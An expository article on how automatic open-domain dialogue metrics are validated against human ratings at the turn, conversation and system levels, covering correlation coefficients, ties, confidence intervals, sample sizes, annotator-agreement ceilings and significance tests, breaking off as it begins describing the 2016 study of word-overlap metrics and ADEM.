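# How automatic dialogue metrics are validated against human ratings of turns, conversations and systems

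## What is correlated with what at each of the three levels

An open-domain dialogue system converses with people on any subject they raise, without a fixed task such as booking a table. The accepted standard for judging its replies is the opinion of human raters. An automatic dialogue metric is a program that scores a response, a conversation or a whole system without asking a person. To validate a metric, researchers collect human ratings, run the metric on the same material and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. They can compute it over single responses, whole conversations or system averages, and a metric that does well at one level can do badly at another.

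### Why open-domain replies are hard to score

An evaluator can check whether a booking system booked the table. Free-form conversation often has no precise goal, and *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the field has no single agreed method for judging it, even with human raters.

A single conversational context can have many good replies, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who reports a break-in to an emergency operator. The operator might ask when it happened, whether anyone is hurt or whether the burglar is still in the house, or might promise to send someone. All of these replies are sensible, but they have almost no words in common.

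This problem most affects metrics that compare the system's reply with a reference response, which is a reply that a person wrote for the same context. The best known is BLEU, a metric from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences in the reply also occur in the reference. In another example from Gupta and colleagues, a diner asks for the check and the system answers that it will fetch it right away. Human raters gave this reply an average of 5 out of 5. The single reference was a question about how the meal was, and the reply scored 0.03 on the version of BLEU that counts two-word sequences. The same reply scored 0.33 against the closest of several human-written references. Over the whole test set, single-reference BLEU ranked human replies below those of three of the four dialogue models compared, while scoring with multiple references ranked the human replies first.

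As references were added, the correlation with human ratings rose steeply over the first three to five and flattened at about eight. Some contexts allow fewer replies than others, though. An invitation to dance, for example, has fewer possible answers than a question about what someone did yesterday. People don't have to write all the references themselves. *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a large language model for five distinct replies to one context. Many newer metrics are reference-free, meaning they take only the conversation and the response as input.

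Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, give the usual reason for using automatic metrics: human evaluation is slow and expensive, so developers save it for the end of a project and need something else while they are still choosing between designs and settings. When Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, had raters judge chatbot conversations on eight qualities, rating every response took a median of about 20 minutes per conversation, and rating the conversation once as a whole took just under three. At the slower rate, 400 conversations would take more than 130 hours.

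### Three units of observation

A correlation is computed from pairs of numbers, here a human score and a metric score for the same item. The item is a turn, a conversation or a system, depending on the level.

At the turn level, each observation is one system response in its context, with one human score (often the mean of several raters' scores) and one metric score. At the dialogue level, each observation is one conversation, which people rate as a whole. The metric may score the whole conversation at once, or score each response and average the results. At the system level, each observation is one dialogue system, with its average human score and average metric score.

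The same collection of conversations therefore yields very different numbers of observations at each level. Finch and colleagues collected 400 conversations, 100 with each of four chatbots, averaging about 30 messages, half of them from the chatbot. Checking a metric against their ratings would involve about 6,000 observations at the turn level, 400 at the dialogue level and four at the system level. Gupta and colleagues used ratings of five responses to each of 100 contexts, counting a human writer as one of the five "systems". They correlated all 500 ratings at the turn level, then averaged the same ratings for each system, which gave five points.

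In a small example with invented numbers, three systems, A, B and C, each hold two conversations, and each conversation contains two system responses. Human ratings run from 1 to 5, and metric scores run from 0 to 1.

| Conversation | Human ratings of its two responses | Metric scores of the two responses | Human rating of the whole conversation | Metric average for the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
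| A1 | 3, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 1, 3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| B1 | 4, 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 2, 4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C1 | 5, 3 | 0.7, 0.7 | 3 | 0.7 |
| C2 | 3, 5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The correlations (Pearson's, defined below) come out as follows.

| Level | Pairs of human and metric scores | Number of pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | (3, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (1, 0.3), (3, 0.3), (4, 0.4) and so on | 12 | 0.20 |
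| Dialogue | (3, 0.5), (1, 0.3), (2, 0.5), (4, 0.5), (3, 0.7), (5, 0.5) | 6 | 0.45 |
| System | (2, 0.4), (3, 0.5), (4, 0.6) | 3 | 1.00 |

A paper could truthfully report any of these figures as the metric's correlation with human judgment. The perfect correlation is computed from three points, which can easily line up by chance.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Validation studies use three correlation coefficients, all of which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. Here, $x_i$ is the human score of observation $i$, $y_i$ is its metric score, and $n$ is the number of observations.

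Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks instead of scores. When no two scores are equal it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of observation $i$. Kendall's coefficient looks at every pair of observations and asks whether the metric puts them in the same order as the human raters. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ pairs in opposite order, $T_x$ pairs with equal human scores only and $T_y$ pairs with equal metric scores only, the common version is

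$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_y)}}$$

The choice of correlation coefficient can change how strong a relationship appears. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2023), in *Towards Multilingual Automatic Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, scored 250 English responses for understandability with a trained metric and obtained a Pearson correlation of 0.38 but a Spearman correlation of 0.19. In the data of Gupta and colleagues, single-reference BLEU with two-word sequences has a Pearson correlation of 0.18, which suggests a weak but real relationship, and a Spearman correlation of only 0.03, which suggests none.

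One problem is that human ratings on a short scale produce many ties. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a tie ratio of 0.84 for the understandability ratings in one set of dialogue responses, where nearly every response was understandable, and 0.11 for the overall quality ratings of the same responses. Language models used as judges also produce ties. GPT-4's scores on a five-point scale had a tie ratio of 0.45, which fell to 0.18 when the researchers averaged ten sampled scores per item.

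Spearman's coefficient gives tied items their average rank, and Kendall's $\tau_b$ adjusts its denominator for ties, but neither coefficient rewards a metric for giving equal scores to two responses that people rated equally. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) illustrates this with six items that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, including the ties. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets only nine right because it gives different scores to the four tied items. Yet Kendall's $\tau_b$ is 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second. The paper proposes reporting the share of all pairs, including ties, on which the metric and people agree, which is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second.

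Outliers mainly distort Pearson's coefficient, and they do the most harm at the system level, where each point carries the most weight. The best evidence comes from machine translation, which has a longer history of such studies. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found that scores from the metric YiSi-2 correlated with human ratings at 0.92 across 22 English–German translation systems. Without two systems that were far worse than the rest, the correlation was −0.01. An outlier can also lower the correlation. For Gujarati–English, the same metric's correlation rose from −0.57 with eleven systems to 0.82 when one was removed. Removing that outlier hides a real error, because the metric had scored that system wrongly.

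Rank-based coefficients limit the effect of an extreme score, because the worst system is only one rank below the next, however bad it is. But when several systems are practically equal in quality, putting them in the wrong order lowers the coefficient as much as confusing a good system with a poor one. After years with this problem, the organisers of the main translation competition switched from Spearman to Pearson in 2014.

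### Pooled and within-group correlation

"Turn-level correlation" can refer to several calculations. Suppose five systems each respond to the same 100 contexts. Researchers can correlate the human and metric scores over all 500 responses at once, which gives a pooled correlation. They can also correlate the five pairs of scores within each context and average the 100 results. This within-context correlation measures how well the metric distinguishes better from worse replies to the same context. Or they can correlate the 100 pairs of scores for each system and average the five results. This within-system correlation measures how well the metric distinguishes a system's better responses from its worse ones.

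Papers use different names for these correlations. Gao and colleagues call the pooled correlation "global", the within-context correlation "input level" and the within-system correlation "item level". Deutsch and colleagues call the within-context correlation "group-by-item". Two papers that both report an item-level correlation may therefore have computed different things, and some papers do not state the grouping.

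In the small example above, the pooled turn-level correlation is 0.20, but the correlations within systems A, B and C are 0, −1 and 0, an average of −0.33. The pooled correlation is positive only because C's responses are better than A's on the whole and also score higher on the metric. The metric doesn't help rank responses from the same system, and for B it ranks them in reverse order.

Each way of grouping the scores removes one influence on the correlation and keeps another. Some contexts are easier than others. Almost any system can answer a greeting, so a metric that gives high scores to all replies to greetings will have higher pooled and within-system correlations. The within-context correlation removes that advantage but retains differences between systems. It also uses very few scores per context. If all the human scores or all the metric scores for a context are equal, the coefficient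 for that context is undefined, and in practice researchers leave it out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that these omissions can inflate the average. When they rounded a translation metric's scores into a few coarse bins, many difficult groups dropped out and the average correlation rose sharply, although the metric had become no better.

Gao and colleagues compared the groupings on 30 sets of ratings for dialogue, summaries, translations and other generated text. Pooled Pearson correlation was the best at separating one metric from another and gave the most stable ranking of metrics when they split the data in half. System-level correlation was the worst at both. Despite the advantages of pooled correlation, a developer who wants a metric to choose among candidate replies needs the within-context correlation, however noisy, and one deciding which of two chatbots to release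 needs the system-level correlation.

### Why the levels can disagree

*Human vs Automatic Metrics* found in 2018 that system-level and sentence-level analyses of the same language generation data gave inconsistent results.

In machine translation, metrics usually correlate strongly with human ratings of systems and much less with human ratings of sentences, as *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) also notes. Simple algebra shows how this happens and that the reverse is equally possible.

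Write the human score of response $j$ from system $i$ as the system's average plus a part specific to that response, and do the same for the metric:

$$H_{ij} = A_i + a_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = B_i + b_{ij}$$

Put both scores on a scale where their total variance is 1. Suppose that 10% of the variance lies between systems and 90% within them, for the human scores and the metric scores alike, and that the response-specific parts are unrelated to the system averages. Let $r_B$ be the correlation between the system averages $A_i$ and $B_i$, and $r_W$ the correlation between the response-specific parts. The covariances add up, so the pooled turn-level correlation is

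$$r_{\text{pooled}} = 0.1\, r_B + 0.9\, r_W$$

If metric X's system averages correlate with the human ones at 0.9 and its response-specific parts correlate at 0.2, its pooled correlation is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. If metric Y's system averages correlate at −0.5 and its response-specific parts at 0.6, its pooled correlation is 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.49. Y has a much higher pooled correlation than X, even though it tends to rank better systems lower.

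The system-level figure in a real study comes from a finite number of responses, so some of the response-specific part survives in each average. If the responses are independent, averaging $n$ of them divides the within-system variance by $n$ and leaves the between-system variance alone:

$$r_{\text{system}} = \frac{0.1\, r_B + (0.9/n)\, r_W}{0.1 + 0.9/n}$$

With 60 responses per system, the within-system variance shrinks from 0.9 to 0.015. Metric X then has a system-level correlation of (0.09 + 0.003) / 0.115, or about 0.81, three times its pooled turn-level correlation. With ten responses per system it would be 0.57, and it cannot exceed 0.9 however many responses are averaged. Metric Y falls to about −0.36 with 60 responses and approaches −0.5 as their number grows. Averaging removes noise, including the quirks of individual raters, and leaves the relationship between metric and ratings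 across systems, whether positive or negative. These are the values to expect over a large population of systems; a study of only five systems can produce very different ones.

The 10% share is an assumption, and real data can be more lopsided. Gao and colleagues use nearly the same two-part model for simulations, and their averages over the 30 sets of ratings fit it well. BLEU had a system-level correlation of 0.52, a within-system correlation of −0.01 and a pooled correlation of 0.21. The same correlations for GPT-4, scoring once on a five-point scale, were 0.92, 0.31 and 0.51. Solving the pooled formula for the between-system share gives roughly 40% for BLEU and a third for GPT-4. These estimates are crude because the inputs are averages over many datasets. On these figures, BLEU's pooled correlation comes almost entirely from differences between systems, so it isn't evidence of even a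 weak ability to recognise good responses.

### A conversation is more than the average of its turns

At the dialogue level, raters answer a different question, about the conversation as a whole. A rater can find each response acceptable on its own but the conversation tedious, because the system repeated or contradicted itself. *Open-Domain Dialogue Quality Evaluation* (2023) treats diversity and consistency as qualities of whole conversations, and engagingness and interestingness as qualities that researchers often define for single turns. The order of turns also matters. Smith and colleagues cite psychological research in which people gave extra weight to what came first and last. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) reports that later turns had more effect on the overall rating in a study of conversations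 with chatbots.

The mean may not be the right way to combine turn scores. *Soda-Eval* (2024) prefers the lowest turn score, reasoning that a conversation with one critical error is not a good conversation, though most of its conversations scored 2 under that rule. For engagement, however, *Predictive Engagement* (2019) reports that taking the minimum or maximum lowered the correlation with the rating of the whole conversation, because good and bad conversations alike contain both dull and lively remarks. The two findings are compatible if a serious error spoils a conversation but a dull remark does not.

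Turn ratings can correlate much more strongly with annotators' ratings of a conversation than with users' ratings of it. In a study of spoken conversations with an Alexa chatbot, *What is wrong with you?*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) had annotators mark each response as appropriate or not and then rate the conversation from 1 to 5. The average of the turn marks correlated at 0.50 with the annotators' overall ratings, but at only 0.16 with the ratings users left after talking to the system. The researchers suggest that users forget earlier parts of a spoken exchange, while annotators can reread the transcript but miss the tone of voice. The users' ratings were not random, since they correlated at 0.38 with the average sentiment of what the users said during the conversation.

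This limits any metric that scores responses one by one and averages the scores. On the Alexa conversations, a metric that reproduced the annotators' turn ratings exactly would still correlate at only 0.50 with their overall ratings and 0.16 with the users' overall ratings.

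## How many turns, conversations and systems a correlation needs

The three-system example above produced a correlation of 1.00, but adding a fourth system could have lowered it sharply. A validation study estimates a correlation from a sample of responses, conversations or systems, and a different sample would give a different figure. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true correlation, which is the one an unlimited sample would produce. If a method for computing 95% intervals works properly, 95% of its intervals over many repeated studies contain the true correlation.

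*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of metrics for generated text, found that validation studies differ in the correlation measures and significance tests they use, and in the quality and quantity of their human ratings.

### The Fisher interval

The standard interval for a correlation uses a transformation that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1915. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so when the true value is high, estimates bunch up just below 1 and trail off towards lower values. The inverse hyperbolic tangent stretches the ends of the scale and turns $r$ into a quantity $z$ that roughly follows a normal distribution:

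$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $z$, and the hyperbolic tangent converts its ends back into correlations. For a correlation of 0.42 over 300 responses, $z$ is 0.448 and the standard error is 0.058. The interval runs from 0.334 to 0.561 on the $z$ scale, or from 0.32 to 0.51 as correlations.

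| Observations | Correlation | $z$ | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 responses | 0.42 | 0.448 | 0.058 | 0.32 to 0.51 |
| 124 conversations | 0.44 | 0.472 | 0.091 | 0.29 to 0.57 |
| 5 systems | 0.93 | 1.658 | 0.707 | 0.27 to 0.995 |

The highest correlation in the table has by far the widest interval. A metric that correlates at 0.93 over five systems may have a true system-level correlation of 0.3. The Fisher interval is undefined for three systems, because the formula divides by zero, and for a perfect correlation, because $z$ is infinite.

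The formula needs small changes for rank-based coefficients. For Spearman's, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\rho^2/2}$, and for Kendall's, it is $\sqrt{0.437/(n-4)}$. Suppose a metric ranks five systems correctly except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Its Spearman correlation is 0.9, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.996, and its Kendall correlation is 0.8, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.98. Both intervals include zero, though the formulas are rough for so few systems.

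Fisher's method assumes that the pairs of scores are independent and that human and metric scores follow a joint normal distribution. Ratings on a five-point scale cannot be exactly normal. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, checked whether system averages were normally distributed for 13 metrics and for human raters on three summarization datasets. A standard test rejected normality for 11 of these 14 sets of averages on one dataset and for none on another. These two datasets had only 16 and 25 systems, and with so few the test can easily miss departures from normality.

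### Ranking a few systems correctly by luck

A metric with no relation to quality ranks systems in a random order. Only one of the $n!$ possible orders of $n$ systems matches the human ranking, so the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 2 for two systems, 1 in 6 for three, 1 in 24 for four and 1 in 120 for five. With five systems, another four orders differ from the human ranking only by a swap of two neighbours, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9. Such a metric would therefore reach a correlation of at least 0.9 in 5 of 120 cases, or about 4% of the time.

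A single result with a 1 in 120 probability of arising by chance would be fairly good evidence, but researchers rarely test only one metric. If they test $k$ independent, useless metrics, the chance that at least one ranks all $n$ systems perfectly is $1-(1-1/n!)^k$.

| Useless metrics tested | 2 systems | 4 systems | 5 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 35% | 8% |
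| 20 | over 99.9% | 57% | 15% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% | 57% |

A study that compares ten metrics with ratings of five qualities on two datasets runs a hundred tests. Real metrics resemble each other, and so do ratings of different qualities, so at least one success by luck is less likely than if the tests were independent. But the expected number of lucky successes stays the same, because when one metric succeeds, similar metrics tend to succeed too.

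The calculation also assumes that a poor metric is equally likely to produce any order, but some systems are easier to rank than closely matched ones. If the five "systems" include a human writer and an obviously broken model, almost any metric may place those two correctly. That leaves only three systems to order, and the chance of a perfect ranking rises to 1 in 6.

### Sample sizes for detecting and comparing correlations

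Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant correlation when a true correlation of a given size exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power with a 5% significance level. Fisher's transformation gives the approximate number of observations needed to detect a true correlation $\rho$:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(\rho)}\right)^2 + 3$$

Detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes about 194 observations, while 0.4 takes about 47 and 0.8 about 10. Turn-level studies can collect this many, but many human evaluations use fewer than 194. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed rating-scale comparisons of language systems from a major 2019 conference and found that 69% used 100 or fewer items and only 18% used more than 200.

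Five systems are too few to reliably detect even a strong correlation. A Pearson correlation over five systems must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.8, a study of five systems would detect it only about one time in three. The true correlation would have to be about 0.96 for the study to have 80% power.

That threshold also matters when a correlation is not significant. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that write research summaries, used three language models as judges and correlated their average scores for five systems. Some pairs of judges did not correlate significantly on two of the measures. With only five systems, even a correlation of 0.87 would not have been significant, so this is weak evidence that the judges disagreed.

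Detecting a correlation only rules out zero, and developers usually want to know which of two metrics is better. If each correlation comes from its own independent sample, the number of observations needed in each is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(\rho_1)-\operatorname{artanh}(\rho_2)}\right)^2 + 3$$

Distinguishing a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.9 takes about 116 systems. Distinguishing 0.2 from 0.3, a more typical contrast at the turn level, takes about 1,380 responses. Gao and colleagues compared correlation measures on six datasets with 5 to 16 systems each, and the dialogue dataset among them, USR, has 5.

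### More responses do not add systems

Averaging over more responses reduces the noise in each system's score, as in the calculation for metrics X and Y above. But with five systems, $n$ in Fisher's formula is still 5, and the extra responses add no evidence about how the metric would score a sixth system.

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) divides a metric's errors in comparing pairs of systems into noise, variance and bias. Noise comes from the limited number of human judgements and variance from the limited number of outputs that the metric scores, so more ratings and outputs reduce them. Bias is the metric's tendency to score the worse system higher even with unlimited data. It can differ from one pair of systems to another, so measuring how often it occurs requires more systems.

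Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured the effect of scoring more outputs. People had judged 100 summaries from each system in two datasets, one with 16 systems and one with 25. The researchers ran the metrics on the whole test set of 11,490 articles instead of the 100 judged ones, which cut the variance of each system's average metric score by about 99%. Confidence intervals that allowed only for the choice of articles became 51% narrower on the first dataset and 16% narrower on the second. Intervals that allowed for the choice of systems became only 1% and 6% narrower.

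Computing more metric scores could not make the human rankings more stable, because the number of human ratings had not changed. When the researchers ranked the systems by human score on each of two random samples of 100 judged articles, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.8 to 0.85.

With few systems, rank-based coefficients are also coarse. Five systems form ten pairs, so without ties Kendall's coefficient can take only 11 values, and many metrics receive the same one. Gao and colleagues tested the difference between every pair of 32 metrics. At the system level, the average p-value was 0.14 with Pearson correlations, 0.34 with Spearman and 0.38 with Kendall, probably partly because the rank-based coefficients are coarser.

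One way around the shortage of systems is to correlate over inputs, which are plentiful. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, take two systems at a time and compute, for each input, the difference between their human scores and the difference between their metric scores. They correlate the two sets of differences over the inputs, square the correlation and average it over all pairs of systems. On six translation datasets, this measure ranked metrics more consistently than existing system-level measures did.

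The result approximates the share of human ratings that researchers can skip by combining the metric's scores with a smaller set of ratings. A value of 0.4 means about 40% fewer ratings for the same precision. A high value doesn't show that the metric can replace people, because squaring removes the sign, so a metric that reliably gives worse outputs higher scores can also get a high value.

### Responses that share a context or a conversation

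Responses to the same context are not independent, because some contexts are easier than others for every system. Responses from the same conversation share a topic, a user and often a rater. Three hundred such responses contain less information than 300 unrelated ones, so a Fisher confidence interval based on $n=300$ is too narrow.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If the responses fall into groups of $m$, and $\rho_g$ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between groups, then for an average score

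$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho_g, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

For a correlation, the loss of precision depends on the grouping of both sets of scores. If human and metric scores are unrelated and both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the correlation is roughly the average of the products $x_i y_i$. Products from different groups are independent, but two products from the same group have a covariance of $\rho_H\rho_M$, where $\rho_H$ and $\rho_M$ are the between-group shares for the human and metric scores. Each response has $m-1$ others in its group, so the variance of the correlation is about $[1+(m-1)\rho_H\rho_M]/n$, with $\rho_H\rho_M$ in place of $\rho_g$. If the metric's scores do not vary between contexts, grouping by context adds little to this variance.

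Suppose a study has 300 responses, five to each of 60 contexts, and differences between contexts account for 0.4 of the variance in human scores and 0.5 of the variance in metric scores. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, which leaves about 167 effective responses. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.42 widens from 0.32–0.51 to about 0.29–0.54. The proportional loss is greater when more responses come from each conversation. With the same shares of variance between conversations, 6,000 responses from 400 conversations, 15 from each, are worth about 1,580 independent ones.

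Responses from the same system also form a group, which matters when researchers want a pooled correlation to hold for new systems. Suppose 300 responses come from five systems, 60 from each, and 40% of the variance in both scores lies between systems, roughly the share estimated above for BLEU. The design effect is then 1 + 59 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 10.4, so the 300 responses carry about as much information as 29 independent ones. The confidence interval for a correlation of 0.42 runs from about 0.06 to 0.68, and it is probably still too narrow because the formula works poorly with only five groups.

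### The ceiling set by annotator agreement

Raters disagree, and no metric can predict the random part of their ratings. Suppose each rating of a response is the sum of a true score $T$, which all raters share, and an error $e$ that is independent from one rater to the next. The correlation between two raters, $p$, is then the share of the variance that comes from $T$:

$$p = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

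Averaging $k$ raters divides the error variance by $k$. Substituting this into the formula gives the reliability of the average, known as the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R_k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(e)/k} = \frac{kp}{1+(k-1)p}$$

A metric that reproduced $T$ exactly would correlate with the average rating at $\sqrt{R_k}$, which is the ceiling. Any other metric's correlation with the average rating is $\sqrt{R_k}$ times its correlation with $T$. With a pairwise agreement of 0.72 and three raters, the reliability $R_k$ is 2.16/2.44, or 0.885, and the ceiling is 0.94.

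| Correlation between two raters | Ceiling with 1 rater | Ceiling with 3 raters | Ceiling with 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

A metric's correlation with a single rater can be higher than the correlation between two raters. If two raters correlate at 0.72, a perfect metric would correlate at 0.85 with either of them, because the metric has no rating error of its own. So a metric that agrees with people more than they agree with each other isn't necessarily a better judge than a person.

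Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what it would be with error-free ratings. A turn-level correlation of 0.42 becomes 0.45 if the ceiling is 0.94, and 0.56 if it is 0.75. Annotator error therefore explains little of the gap between 0.42 and 1 when raters agree well.

If nearly every response is understandable, the true scores hardly vary, and small errors are enough to produce a low correlation between even careful raters. Raters can also agree because they share a bias. If they all favour long replies, that preference counts as part of $T$, and a metric that rewards length will correlate better with their ratings. At the system level, averaging over many responses removes most of the independent error, so the ceiling is usually close to 1 and the small number of systems is the more serious limit.

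### Testing the difference between two metrics

When one metric's correlation is significantly different from zero and another's is not, it is a common mistake to conclude that the first metric is better. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) call this inference a fallacy in *cocor*, which describes their software package for comparing correlations. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, shows that the two correlations can be almost equal. With 120 observations, a correlation of 0.180 is significant and one of 0.179 is not.

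The right approach is to test the difference directly. When two metrics score the same responses, both correlations use the same human ratings, so they tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. Williams' test takes this into account. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two metrics' correlations with human ratings, $r_{12}$ for the correlation between the metrics and $\bar r$ for the mean of $r_1$ and $r_2$, it computes

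$$t = (r_1-r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-3)(1+r_{12})}{2R+\bar r^2\,\frac{n-3}{n-1}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

where $R = 1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2+2r_1r_2r_{12}$. If the true correlations are equal and the scores are normal, $t$ approximately follows Student's distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom.

*A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) describes two metrics that correlate at 0.70 and 0.72 with 500 human judgements. Whether that difference is significant depends on how strongly the metrics correlate with each other. If they correlate at 0.95, $t$ is 2.04 and the difference is just significant at the 5% level. If they correlate at 0.80, $t$ is 1.06 and the difference is not significant. Testing both metrics on the same systems also reduces the number of systems needed to distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.9. If the metrics correlate with each other at 0.9, a related test that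 uses Fisher's transformation needs about 36 systems instead of 116.

Five systems are still far too few to show that one metric is better than another. If two metrics have system-level correlations of 0.95 and 0.60 with human ratings, and a correlation of 0.7 with each other, Williams' test gives a $t$ of 2.05 with two degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.18. The main machine translation competition also uses this test and declares every metric that no other metric significantly beats a winner, so it often has several winners. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that nine metrics shared first place for Chinese–English in 2017.

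Williams' test also assumes normal data. García-Pérez simulated ten tests for this kind of comparison and found that five had unacceptable error rates even with normal data. The other five performed about equally well, but none was reliable under every departure from normality in the study.

### Resampling inputs, systems or both

Bootstrapping avoids the assumption of normality. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the data, allowing repeats, and recomputes the correlation. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The variation it reflects depends on what the researcher resamples. Resampling inputs, such as contexts or articles, estimates how the correlation would vary with new inputs for the same systems, while resampling systems estimates how it would vary with new systems on the same inputs. Resampling systems and inputs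 together estimates how it would vary if both were new. Resampling each context with all its responses also accounts for the dependence between those responses.

Deutsch and colleagues compared these options in their 2021 study of summarisation metrics. They split the systems and articles in each dataset into halves, computed a 95% interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. They repeated this 1,000 times. The shares of intervals that contained the other half's system-level Pearson correlation were as follows.

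| Method | 58 systems, 48 inputs | 16 systems, 100 inputs | 25 systems, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher interval | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Resampling inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resampling systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resampling both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

The researchers took 95% as the target and recommended resampling both systems and inputs. That target is rather strict because the correlation in the other half has its own sampling error. Under normal theory, a correct 95% interval would contain that correlation only about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, the Fisher intervals did reasonably well on two of the three datasets. Resampling inputs alone still produced intervals that were much too narrow, which suggests that the choice of systems causes more of the uncertainty than the choice of inputs.

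Resampling both the systems and the documents they summarised gave wide intervals. For ROUGE-2, a summarisation metric that counts shared two-word sequences, the interval for the system-level Kendall correlation was 0.49 to 0.74 with 58 systems and −0.09 to 0.84 with 16. On the smaller set, the metric might order from 9% to 54% of system pairs differently from people.

Researchers can use a permutation test to compare two metrics' correlations with human ratings without assuming normality. They put both metrics' scores on a common scale, swap the two scores for each output with probability one half, and recompute the difference between the two correlations. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions that produce a larger difference than the observed one.

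Deutsch and colleagues tested this method on a case with a known answer. They compared ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, with a version they weakened by giving it only a random part of each summary. The permutation test detected the difference more often than a paired bootstrap did, and Williams' test almost never detected it. They attribute this failure to the moderate correlations in summarisation. In translation data with average correlations of about 0.9, Williams' test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics, but only three after they shifted the average to 0.6. They also corrected for the number of comparisons with the Bonferroni method, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten comparisons, each must reach 0.005 instead of 0.05.

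Resampling systems is unreliable when a dataset has only five. A bootstrap sample of five usually contains three or four different systems, but about 10% of samples contain only one or two. With two systems, the Pearson correlation is 1 or −1 unless their scores tie, because two points always lie on a straight line. With one system, it is undefined. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found bootstrap intervals unreliable for a related purpose, comparing average scores in AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

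## The 2016 study of word-overlap metrics and the learned metric ADEM

When researchers began training neural networks for open-ended conversation in the mid-2010s, many reported BLEU scores. The evidence that BLEU agreed with human raters came from translation, and hardly anyone had checked whether it also held for conversation. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) checked this for BLEU and several similar metrics in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. A year later, some of the same researchers proposed a replacement called ADEM, a neural network trained on human ratings.

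### One hundred responses from each of two datasets

Liu and colleagues took 20 contexts from casual Twitter conversations and 20 from technical help conversations in the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus. They paired each context with five responses. One was a random utterance from elsewhere in the data, and one came from a person. Two models each selected a response from existing utterances. TF-IDF matches texts by their distinctive words, and the Dual Encoder is a neural network that estimates how well an utterance fits a context. HRED, a neural network that writes new responses, generated the fifth.

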